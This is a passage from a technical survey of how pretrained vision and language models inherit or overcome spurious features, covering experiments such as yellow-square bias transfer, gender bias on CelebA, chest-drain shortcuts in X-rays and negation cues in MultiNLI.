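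Original-head WGA can also improve with model size if the classes are balanced. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and found that larger networks generally had higher WGA with suitable class balancing, but not without it. Zhang reports that, with the mixture method, WGA on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% with 3.4 million weights to 81.1% with 88 million. The dependence on class balancing may help explain why Ghosal and Li, who used standard training, found no steady benefit from size with ImageNet-1k pretraining.

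These gains could come from better features, a better head or both, and neither paper reports a balanced readout for the different sizes. The networks are also small by current standards. A stronger test of Kumar's prediction would be to fine-tune several larger backbones on Waterbirds with every counterexample removed, then compare each one's balanced readout with its frozen version's. If distortion grows with feature quality, the fine-tuned networks should fall further behind their frozen versions as the backbones improve.

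## Reliance on spurious features inherited from pretraining

Fine-tuning can damage useful pretrained features, but it can also leave harmful ones in place. In *bias transfer*, a model still relies on a spurious feature it learned in pretraining after being adapted to a new task. The fine-tuning data may not contain this shortcut at all, whereas in Waterbirds they do.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a reliance unchanged

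*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) explains the effect with a linear classifier. Training on the target inputs can't change the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them, so if the source classifier relied on a cue in such a direction, the adapted one relies on it just as much. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer target examples than input dimensions. Cohen-Wang's argument about pretraining uses the same algebra.

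Suppose the source weights are (1, 2), and the target data are (1, 0) with correct output 1.5 and (−1, 0) with correct output −1.5. Minimizing the squared error moves the first weight to 1.5 but can't move the second, because the second coordinate of every target input is 0. Training therefore ends at (1.5, 2).

| Input | Correct output | Fine-tuned from (1, 2) | Trained from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
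| (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The two classifiers agree on every input without the cue, so an ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the inherited reliance on it. The surviving weights can help or harm, depending on what the model learned in pretraining.

The argument applies less directly to a deep network, because users normally replace the source head with a new one. The network still inherits how its features respond to the cue, so the cue can change the prediction if it changes features that the new head uses for the target classes.

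### A yellow square on dogs

To test whether networks inherit spurious features from pretraining, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some images from the 118 dog classes in ImageNet-1k and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on these data and adapted it to several smaller datasets whose training images contained no squares. They then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified test images that the network misclassifies once the square is added. Because the square can also cause errors by hiding part of the object, they compared the results with those of a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

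With a frozen backbone, the network pretrained with the squares was consistently more sensitive to them across the target datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. When the team repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other architectures, all of them seemed more resistant than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning. The main results all use ResNet-18, so they may overstate how much of this sensitivity a fully fine-tuned network inherits.

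Adding the square to more dog pictures made the source network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after adaptation showed no clear trend. Some sensitivity transferred even when only a small fraction of the pretraining images had the square. The lack of a trend may be because a more frequent cue mainly gets more weight in the source head, which adaptation discards. If so, the source network's predictions are a poor guide to how much bias will transfer.

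### People, age and gender

The team also tested natural cues. They chose pictures of dogs with people and cats without people from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two animals apart, then adapted it using 485 images of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. The network remained highly sensitive to people, whether the backbone was frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned. This matches the linear argument, since no target image contained a person.

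On CelebA, the task was to tell old faces from young ones. The biased source data had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The target data had 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of old and young people within each gender. It came in three versions, with women making up 100%, 80% or 50% of the faces.

In all three versions, networks pretrained on the biased source were more sensitive to gender than networks pretrained on a balanced one, even after full fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women. Under the linear account, such data would eventually correct the weight on gender. Because the source and target tasks were the same, the network may have started with a low loss on most faces and therefore changed its features little during the 20 epochs of training.

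### Cues from the original ImageNet

Bias can transfer even when the pretraining data hasn't been altered. Salman's team found that overlaying a yellow circle on ImageNet pictures shifted a standard network's predictions toward "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern shifted them toward "chainlink fence". Although CIFAR-10 has neither class, overlaying the same shapes on its test images heavily skewed the predictions of networks adapted from ImageNet toward particular CIFAR-10 classes. The shapes did not have this effect on networks trained from random weights.

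The skew appeared with both frozen features and full fine-tuning. It also appeared with the fence pattern on pictures of birds, flowers, food and scenes.

This comparison shows that ImageNet pretraining causes the sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the tennis ball and fence classes are responsible. Networks trained on other round or patterned objects might respond the same way. Removing the two classes before pretraining would test this.

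### When to freeze the backbone

Whether freezing the backbone is safe depends on the target data. In another version of the yellow-square experiment, Salman and colleagues added squares to the target training images at random across the classes, so that the square no longer predicted any label. Full fine-tuning on this balanced data removed the bias, but training with a frozen backbone did not fully remove it.

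A small example shows how full fine-tuning can succeed where training only a linear head on a frozen backbone fails. Suppose the backbone has a single feature, z = x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is the spurious cue. Both take the values +1 and −1 independently, and the correct output is x₁. The best least-squares head multiplies z by 1/(1² + 2²) = 0.2. For the input (−1, +1), it gives 0.2 × (−1 + 2) = 0.2, which has the wrong sign. No other multiplier gets the sign right for all four combinations. Full fine-tuning can solve the problem by reducing the coefficient of x₂ from 2 to zero.

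With a second feature that responded only to x₂, a balanced head could cancel the cue, which seems closer to the situation on Waterbirds.

The main argument for freezing pretrained features is that full fine-tuning can distort them. This matters most when the features are good and the shortcut is in the target data. In Trivedi's experiment with digits and photographs, the fully fine-tuned network relied on the digit much more than the linear probe did. Full fine-tuning is more useful when the shortcut comes from pretraining and the target data include enough examples that contradict it.

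If the spurious cue never appears in the target data, neither partial nor full fine-tuning reliably removes the model's reliance on it, although full fine-tuning may weaken it. If the cue still predicts the label, training does not penalize the model for using it, and *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that reliance on annotation text in chest X-rays survived both kinds of fine-tuning.

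### Correcting the bias with fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) argue that small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct much of the inherited bias. They trained all layers of a ResNet-50 and studied two kinds of bias, spurious correlations and underrepresentation.

Researchers pretrained one network to predict gender on CelebA and three control networks to predict hats, bangs or chubbiness. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias from spurious correlations as the difference between women and men in the *false positive rate*, the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it. The gender network was no more biased than the most biased control for seven attributes, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags.

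Transfer was stronger when the attribute correlated more with gender, and when it was harder to learn than gender. More fine-tuning data usually reduced the effect. The gender network and the control reached similar levels of bias after about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags. But more data can't be expected to correct a reliance on gender when gender helps predict the labels in that data. On a version of MS-COCO chosen for its strong link between objects and gender, the gap grew when the data increased from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

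The team next tested whether changing the fine-tuning data could reduce bias in networks with ordinary pretrained weights. The table's second column gives the share of women among the fine-tuning images with the label. This share stayed at 20% in the test data. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random image with the label above a random one without it. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

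| Task, starting weights and method | Women among labeled images | AUC | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebags, MoCo, new images | 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| | 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| | 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Eyebags, MoCo, reweighted images | 20% | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| | 30% | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| | 40% | 0.86 | −0.17 |
| Chair, Places, new images | 20% | 0.84 | −0.024 |
| | 40% | 0.84 | −0.002 |

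For eyebags, increasing the share of women from 20% to 30% reduced the gap by about 40% with no loss of AUC. Reweighting existing images also helped, but less. A network that stops using gender can be expected to lose some AUC, because gender still predicts the label in the test data.

These results show how to reduce bias in the final network, but not how much of that bias came from pretraining. The original fine-tuning data also link eyebags to men, so a network could learn the shortcut from fine-tuning alone. Repeating the interventions with the gender network and its controls would separate inherited bias from bias learned during fine-tuning.

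### Underrepresented kinds of object

To study the second kind of bias, Wang and Russakovsky split a label into two subcategories, such as blond and brown hair within "light hair". They pretrained one network on each subcategory using FairFace, a collection of face photographs, then fine-tuned both on the combined label using CelebA. They measured bias by how much lower the AUC on one subcategory was for the network that had not seen it in pretraining than for the network that had.

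Over 12 pairs of attributes, the average loss was 0.124 with 128 fine-tuning images and 0.036 with 1,024, even though the positive examples were split evenly between the two subcategories. In a further test, the unseen subcategory initially made up only 10% of the positive examples. Raising its share to 30% was enough to match the network pretrained on that subcategory in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

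They also tested household objects from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street and the rest from MS-COCO, recognized 8.4% of the objects. Pretraining on GeoDE, which is more diverse than ImageNet, raised this to 13.1%. Increasing the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%, a larger gain than changing the pretraining dataset.

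However, all three networks were poor classifiers, even though an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five. Also, only the ImageNet network received the additional Dollar Street images. These images compensated for its disadvantage, but the GeoDE network might have improved as much with them.

### Can balanced data always remove the bias?

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square experiment but not the CelebA one, where gender bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. A shortage of images probably doesn't explain the difference either, because Salman's team used 10,000 faces and the eyebags networks converged after about 4,096.

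The source tasks may explain the difference. Salman's networks learned to predict age in both stages, so they could keep age features that already included gender. Wang and Russakovsky's gender network had to learn a new attribute. Pretraining one network on each source task, with the same architecture and target images, would test this. A balanced readout before and after fine-tuning would also show whether the remaining bias was in the backbone or the head.

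Wang and Russakovsky also contrast their small fine-tuning sets with the full CelebA dataset used by Kirichenko and colleagues. But that team used the full set to train the backbone and only a few hundred images to fit the balanced head.

### Position in vision transformers

Pretraining can also make a network rely on where something appears in a picture. A vision transformer adds a position embedding, a set of numbers that encodes location, to each image patch. Photographers tend to center their subjects, so position helps on many datasets. Position is largely irrelevant to the label on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but it partly defines the label on SVHN, where the task is to read the middle digit of a house number.

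Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured this reliance as

φₚ/(φₚ + φᵢ),

where φₚ and φᵢ are the estimated contributions of the position embeddings and the image to the prediction. They estimated φₚ by shuffling the embeddings among the patches. A small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2, more than a network trained on EuroSAT.

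Bruintjes and van Gemert then trained the same architecture on five datasets, from both random and pretrained weights. The fine-tuned networks relied on position slightly less than those trained from scratch. The researchers write that ImageNet pretraining passes some position bias on to later networks, but this comparison doesn't show a net increase in reliance on position. They trained each network only once, so the small reduction could be due to chance.

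The pretraining method also seems to affect how strongly features encode position. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each patch's coordinates from its frozen features, using microscope images of materials with no preferred direction. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average position, was 0.97 for DINOv3, 0.86 for the small DINOv2 and 0.79 for a masked autoencoder, but only 0.12 for CLIP and 0.07 for a supervised ImageNet transformer. Supervision doesn't always prevent features from encoding position, since SAM, a segmentation network that began as a masked autoencoder, scored 0.77.

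The position information affected later tasks. When the team used a few hand-drawn labels to train a classifier to separate the materials in battery images, the DINOv2 features led to errors that depended on location. With so few labels, position can correlate with the classes by chance, and few labeled examples break that correlation. Adding labels or placing them closer together can reduce these errors.

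Setting DINOv2's four most position-dependent features to zero lowered R² only from 0.86 to 0.84. Changing the architecture worked better. The team replaced the position embeddings with a method based only on distances between patches, then trained the network to reproduce its original features. R² fell below zero, and performance on ordinary segmentation benchmarks stayed about the same. When they used a fixed encoding of absolute position instead, the network learned the bias again.

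These measurements use the features of single patches. Image classifiers often average over patches, which could cancel much of the position information. The results therefore don't show that DINO-based classifiers rely on position to the same extent.

### Text, people and social bias in CLIP

CLIP's features respond strongly to written text, which helps match pictures with captions but can mislead a new classifier trained on those features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on pretrained ResNet-50 features to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish in ImageNet pictures. They tested the classifiers on trucks with an added logo and on a class-balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people.

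| Network | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo substantially hurt only CLIP, while people in the picture hurt Barlow Twins most. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such failures more to the training method than to the data. The contrast between Barlow Twins and the supervised network supports this, but CLIP differs in both its method and its pretraining images, so either could explain its result. The target data matter too, because some of ImageNet's garbage truck images contain logos that a head can learn to use.

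Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with the logo to 85.0% without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Correcting the backbone this way could help every classifier built on it, but would harm tasks where the text is a core feature.

Evidence on social bias is mixed. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that biases in CLIP's features carried over to zero-shot image and text retrieval, where no weights change. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biases also persist when CLIP becomes part of a larger system. The researchers connected ten frozen CLIP backbones to the same frozen language model, trained only a small network between them, and measured bias in question answering and image captioning.

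They calculated 28 rank correlations between bias before and after this training. The strongest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. They suggest that adapting to the same language model makes the backbones' features converge. The average similarity between these features rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, which supports this explanation.

With only ten backbones, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily miss moderate transfer. It also tests only whether more biased backbones lead to more biased systems. The correlations could be close to zero even if every system inherited bias, as long as all ten backbones passed on a similar amount.

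## Satellite images, chest X-rays and text

Birds, faces and everyday objects are common in pretraining photographs, which may be why frozen features do so well on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues also applied their readout to tasks further from the pretraining data, including satellite images, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences.

### Three kinds of spurious feature

*FMOW* (Functional Map of the World) is part of the WILDS benchmark collection. The task is to assign satellite images to 62 kinds of building or land use. The groups are five world regions, regardless of the label. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, while Africa and Oceania supply about 2% each. A network can use the region here, as long as it works well in regions with few training images.

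*CXR-14* is a collection of chest X-rays used here to test detection of pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so a drain in the image usually means the patient has already been diagnosed. A classifier that looks for drains is therefore of little use for new patients. The validation set has 10,714 images without pneumothorax, 204 with pneumothorax but no drain, and 300 with both. It has no labeled group with a drain but no pneumothorax.

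*MultiNLI* is the most similar to Waterbirds. The task is to decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains a negation word and follows from the first.

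The table shows how much a new head improved networks after standard training. The CXR-14 scores are the AUC for whichever of the two sick groups is harder to tell from healthy patients. BERT is a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Network | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMOW | ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 41.6% |
| CXR-14 | DenseNet-121 | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 67.5% | 72.6% |

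### Satellite images

The 10-point gain on FMOW probably comes both from giving the five regions equal weight and from training the new head on newer images. The training images date from before 2016, and the validation and test images date from 2016 and 2017. Izmailov and colleagues think the dates matter, because FMOW was the only dataset where a new head improved their best group DRO networks, from 33.1% to 42.5%. Training another head on validation images without balancing the regions would separate the two effects.

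ImageNet weights are useful even for satellite images, since networks that started from random weights did poorly on them. But the ImageNet weights are mainly a starting point, because training on the task improved every network.

The best network, a ConvNeXt Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached a worst-region accuracy of 50.6% with the readout. The best entry on the WILDS leaderboard had 47.6%, but the readout fits a head on validation images, which the leaderboard's standard rules don't allow. The team didn't try larger ConvNeXts on FMOW because of the compute required.

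Training methods that help on photographs don't always help on other data. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, improved the readout on Waterbirds and CelebA. On FMOW's satellite images, it lowered the readout from 42% without augmentation to 30%, perhaps because blending obscures fine detail.

### The missing group in chest X-rays

A simple model shows why a new head helps so little on CXR-14. Suppose the network's score is

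a + w·d,

where a is the evidence from the lungs, d is 1 if there is a drain and 0 otherwise, and w is the head's weight on the drain. The harder comparison is between sick patients without a drain and healthy patients. If no healthy patient has a drain, then d = 0 for everyone in this comparison, and changing w doesn't affect the ranking. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the new head helps mainly by reducing the weight on the background.

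This is why Izmailov and colleagues didn't balance the groups when fitting the new head. They weren't trying to remove the reliance on drains, so any gain had to come from weighting the other features better.

The missing group, images with a drain but no pneumothorax, does exist, but nobody had labeled it. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, trained a network to detect drains in the images without pneumothorax. It labeled 10,494 of the 22,931 test images in that category as showing a drain, but its labels are unreliable. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, inspected five images and found drains in three that the network had labeled "no drain". If many patients without pneumothorax have drains, relying on drains does lower the worst-group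 score, because it ranks those patients above patients who have pneumothorax but no drain.

Pedersen and colleagues used the same labels to test a newer network, fitting linear probes on MedCLIP, which was pretrained on chest X-rays and reports. AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. They cite an earlier DenseNet-121 with a much larger gap, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

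MedCLIP's probe may still rely on drains despite the small gap. Each of Pedersen's subgroups contains both sick and healthy patients. If the team calculated AUC within each subgroup, drains couldn't affect the ranking, because either everyone in a subgroup has one or nobody does. A better test would rank sick patients without drains against healthy patients with them.

Sourget and colleagues tested six CLIP-type networks for chest X-rays with text-derived heads. Five detected pneumothorax better when the patients who had it also had chest drains, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a precision–recall measure adjusted for how common the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this isn't evidence of robustness because it was no better than guessing at detecting pneumothorax in another X-ray collection.

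### ImageNet or medical pretraining?

Pretraining on medical images might be safer for medical tasks. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source Matters* by comparing ImageNet with RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MR and ultrasound images. They fully fine-tuned four convolutional architectures on small datasets, with 248 X-rays or 500 CT slices for detecting lung masses and 400 X-rays for detecting atelectasis, the collapse of lung tissue.

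They then added a cue to the lung-mass images, either a small text tag, slight smoothing or faint noise. For atelectasis, the cue was the patient's gender. In training, the cue appeared in between 0% and 100% of the positive images and in none of the negative ones. In the shifted test set, every negative image had the cue, so the test covered a group that was absent from training, as with healthy patients who have drains.

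On the CT slices, adding the tag lowered the AUC of ImageNet-pretrained networks from 0.84 to 0.02, so images without a mass almost always scored higher than images with one. With RadImageNet, the AUC fell to 0.22. Smoothing lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet. The pattern was similar on X-rays for the tag, smoothing and gender, though for gender the two pretraining datasets differed by only 0.12 on average.

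Juodelyte and colleagues conclude in their abstract that ImageNet-pretrained networks are much more prone to overfit to such cues. The comparison is fair, but an AUC of 0.22 is far worse than guessing, so medical pretraining didn't stop networks from relying on the tag. It also didn't protect against noise in X-rays, which both kinds of network relied on heavily. The researchers point out that RadImageNet contains no X-rays and that this type of noise is less common in its images.

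Networks trained from random weights tended to classify every X-ray as having no mass, which is the only reason they seemed immune to the cues. On the balanced CT data, their performance fell about as much as that of the networks pretrained on ImageNet.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining images' subject matter. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) notes that RadImageNet also differs from ImageNet in color, number of classes and diversity, since its images come from a limited number of patients. The RadImageNet networks also trained for about twice as long, an average of 141 epochs compared with 72. All the scores come from original heads, so it is unclear whether the RadImageNet features contain less information about the tag or the heads give it less weight. Because the cues are artificial, the team could find out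 by adding the tag to half of each class and fitting a balanced readout.

### Newer medical backbones and chest tubes

Chest tubes are a naturally occurring cue that allows a similar test of newer backbones. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared six medical transformers with two general ones on 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax. A chest tube appears in 74% of the images with pneumothorax and 11% of those without.

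They looked separately at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. The table shows what share of these a linear probe on frozen features detected for six of the eight backbones.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Without tube | With tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | Labeled X-rays | 48.3% | 93.9% |
| MedImageInsight | Medical images and text | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| RAD-DINO | X-rays, self-supervised | 51.7% | 93.5% |
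| BiomedCLIP | Figures and text from scientific articles | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| DINOv2 | General images, self-supervised | 58.3% | 83.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | General images and text | 44.0% | 86.7% |

One table in the paper labels these numbers as AUC, but the text calls them sensitivity, which fits better because most are simple fractions of 24 to 32 images, about as many as each test fold would contain. The paper also goes too far in describing the results without a tube as no better than random guessing. A detector that misses half of the hard cases can still raise few false alarms, and these probes had overall AUCs between 0.87 and 0.96.

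A shortcut is a more likely explanation for the gap than small pneumothoraces without a tube being harder to see. When networks had to segment (outline) the pneumothorax, most did slightly better on images without a tube.

Medical pretraining did not shrink the gap, which ranges from 34 to 47 points across the six medical backbones, compared with 26 for DINOv2 and 43 for SigLIP 2. This seems to contradict *Source Matters*, but that paper used a different cue, a text tag with no diagnostic meaning. A network can learn little about such a tag from medical images, whereas tubes are common in chest X-rays and radiologists mention them in reports. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that RAD-DINO is especially good at recognizing lines and tubes. Pretraining on data close to the task can thus improve recognition of the spurious feature as well as the core one.

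Fine-tuning raised detection of pneumothorax in images without a tube from 50% to 72% for MedImageInsight and from 48% to 59% for Ark+, with no significant change for the other models. The learning rate for the backbone was very small, so these results are only weak evidence of what stronger fine-tuning would do. Li and colleagues' data would allow a better test because it includes 266 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, the group that CXR-14 lacks. That is enough for a balanced set of 1,064 images.

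Even a balanced readout could miss small findings. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted tiny changes in X-rays and tried to detect them from the features of frozen transformers. The AUC was between 0.500 and 0.524, essentially chance, when they used the single vector that summarizes the whole image, but close to 1 when they used only the features of the patches containing the change. On real lesions, patch features from inside a box drawn by radiologists gave an AUC of at least 0.899.

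The box gives the probe a location that a real classifier would have to find. Still, the experiment shows that a backbone can encode a small core feature that its summary vector loses. A low readout score on such a task therefore doesn't prove that the backbone failed to learn the feature during pretraining.

### Sentence pairs

Izmailov and colleagues' results on MultiNLI suggest that the readout can also underestimate a pretrained language model. They applied the readout to four models, including DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, before and after training on the task. The "label" columns show WGA for predicting the relation between the sentences, where guessing would score about 33%. The "negation" columns show WGA for predicting whether the second sentence contains a negation word, where guessing would score 50%.

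| Model | Label, before | Negation, before | Label, after | Negation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 57.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

Training on the task raised the core feature's score by 23 to 42 points, far more than on Waterbirds. The spurious feature, negation, also became easier to read out in all four models, though only slightly in the two DeBERTa models. After training, it was hardest to read out in DeBERTa-Large, the model with the best core features.

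A second experiment varied BERT-Base's starting weights and trained each version on MultiNLI.

| Pretraining | Original head | Label readout | Negation readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 26.0% | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| English Wikipedia and books | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Wikipedia in many languages | 62.1% | 72.0% | 83.9% |

The randomly initialized model learned to detect negation words almost perfectly but learned little about how sentences relate. Pretraining raised the core feature's score by 28 points, and the choice of pretraining text mattered much less.

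Together, the two tables show that a frozen readout can miss most of what pretraining contributes. Frozen BERT-Base scores 37.4%, below the 45.4% of the model trained from a random start, but after training on the same data, BERT-Base scores far higher. Pretraining must have given it something that makes the relation between sentences much easier to learn, even though a linear head can't use it before that training.

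### Learning from rare counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) helps explain the advantage. This earlier study examined a different shortcut in MultiNLI, where the second sentence of a pair usually follows from the first if it repeats words from it. A test set called HANS contains pairs where this rule fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists".

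BERT-Base scored 49.9% on HANS when trained from random weights and 62.5% when pretrained. BERT-Large scored 71.4%, and RoBERTa-Large, which has a similar design but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

The team traced these gains to a few counterexamples in MultiNLI. Only 727 of its 393,000 training pairs have a second sentence that uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. When the team removed high-overlap counterexamples, starting with the clearest, accuracy on HANS fell. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models were close to random guessing and no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

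Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare examples, but they still needed those examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' image experiments are consistent with this, as is the sharp fall in WGA when Ghosal and Li removed most of the images of waterbirds on land.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the task. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognize questions with the same meaning and tested them on PAWS, where paired questions share their words but often differ in meaning. Only 247 of the 364,000 training pairs were counterexamples, and pretraining hardly helped. RoBERTa-Large scored 39.5%, compared with 40.6% for BERT-Base trained from random weights. The PAWS sentences are also harder than those in HANS. When trained directly on examples of each kind, models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

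Longer training helped too. BERT-Base's ordinary accuracy leveled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA, where original-head WGA declined. One difference is that their BERT models never fitted all of MultiNLI, even after long training, and larger models had higher WGA.

### Larger language models

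Larger models made it possible to skip training on the biased data. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 16 random training examples in its prompt. It scored 73.7% on PAWS, about 34 points above the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models, and 75.3% on HANS, slightly below RoBERTa-Large. The PAWS result can't be attributed to size alone, because GPT-3 is much larger than those models but also never trained on the hundreds of thousands of biased pairs.

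The examples in a prompt can introduce bias, much like the data used to fit a head. Si and colleagues asked GPT-3 which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations. With a balanced prompt, GPT-3 was right on 89.2% of the ambiguous sentences that match gender stereotypes and 81.1% of those that contradict them. When all the examples in the prompt were ambiguous sentences that matched stereotypes, those figures changed to 93.4% and 42.4%.

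Larger models aren't reliably better at resisting spurious patterns. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that spurious patterns in the prompt misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task where small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the spurious pattern and became consistently wrong. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights on an instruction task in which 90% of the examples were spurious. The largest model did best with only one of the three training methods.

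Pretraining can also create the shortcut. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that open-weight models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", and traced this bias to pretraining. The models respond to the negation internally, but some attention modules override it, and disabling these modules largely restores the right preference. As with many image classifiers, the models have the core information but give it too little weight.

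### Which findings depend on the pretraining data?

The ranking of pretraining methods depends on the task. Yang and colleagues applied DFR to the same kinds of pretrained network on Waterbirds and on CheXpert, another chest X-ray dataset. The table shows WGA after fine-tuning and DFR.

| Network | Pretraining | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ImageNet-1k labels | 90.2% | 72.2% |
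| ResNet | ImageNet-21k labels | 90.2% | 70.0% |
| ResNet | SimCLR on ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B | OpenAI's CLIP | 78.2% | 68.8% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k labels | 80.4% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k labels | 87.2% | 69.1% |

ImageNet-21k improves the transformer by 7 points on Waterbirds but not on CheXpert, where its many bird classes don't help. SimCLR is 9 points behind supervised pretraining on Waterbirds and slightly ahead on CheXpert. The differences on CheXpert are small and may be noise, but there is no reason here to expect a ranking from bird photographs to hold for X-rays.

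Whether frozen features are nearly sufficient also depends on how close the pretraining data is to the task. They are nearly sufficient for Waterbirds but not for FMOW or MultiNLI. In the X-ray comparison by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning raised overall AUC for pneumothorax by less than 0.01 for all six medical backbones, but by 0.024 for SigLIP 2. Pretraining closer to the task doesn't need much data. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* reports that continued pretraining on as few as 30,000 of a hospital's own images can beat publicly released weights.

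Even the advantage over random weights is uncertain when the pretraining data are very different from the target data. SegFormer, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, had an AUC of 0.887 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.869 for a fine-tuned DINOv2. SegFormer also used larger images, which may explain its higher AUC. On FMOW, ImageNet weights clearly beat random ones, although satellite images look very different from those in ImageNet.

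Other findings are more consistent across types of data. On FMOW and MultiNLI, as on Waterbirds, Group DRO learned features that were hardly better than those from standard training. Models also need counterexamples to the shortcut in photographs, medical images and text. The RadImageNet networks in *Source Matters* and the pretrained language models on HANS both failed when training included few or no such examples, even though their pretraining was relatively close to the task.
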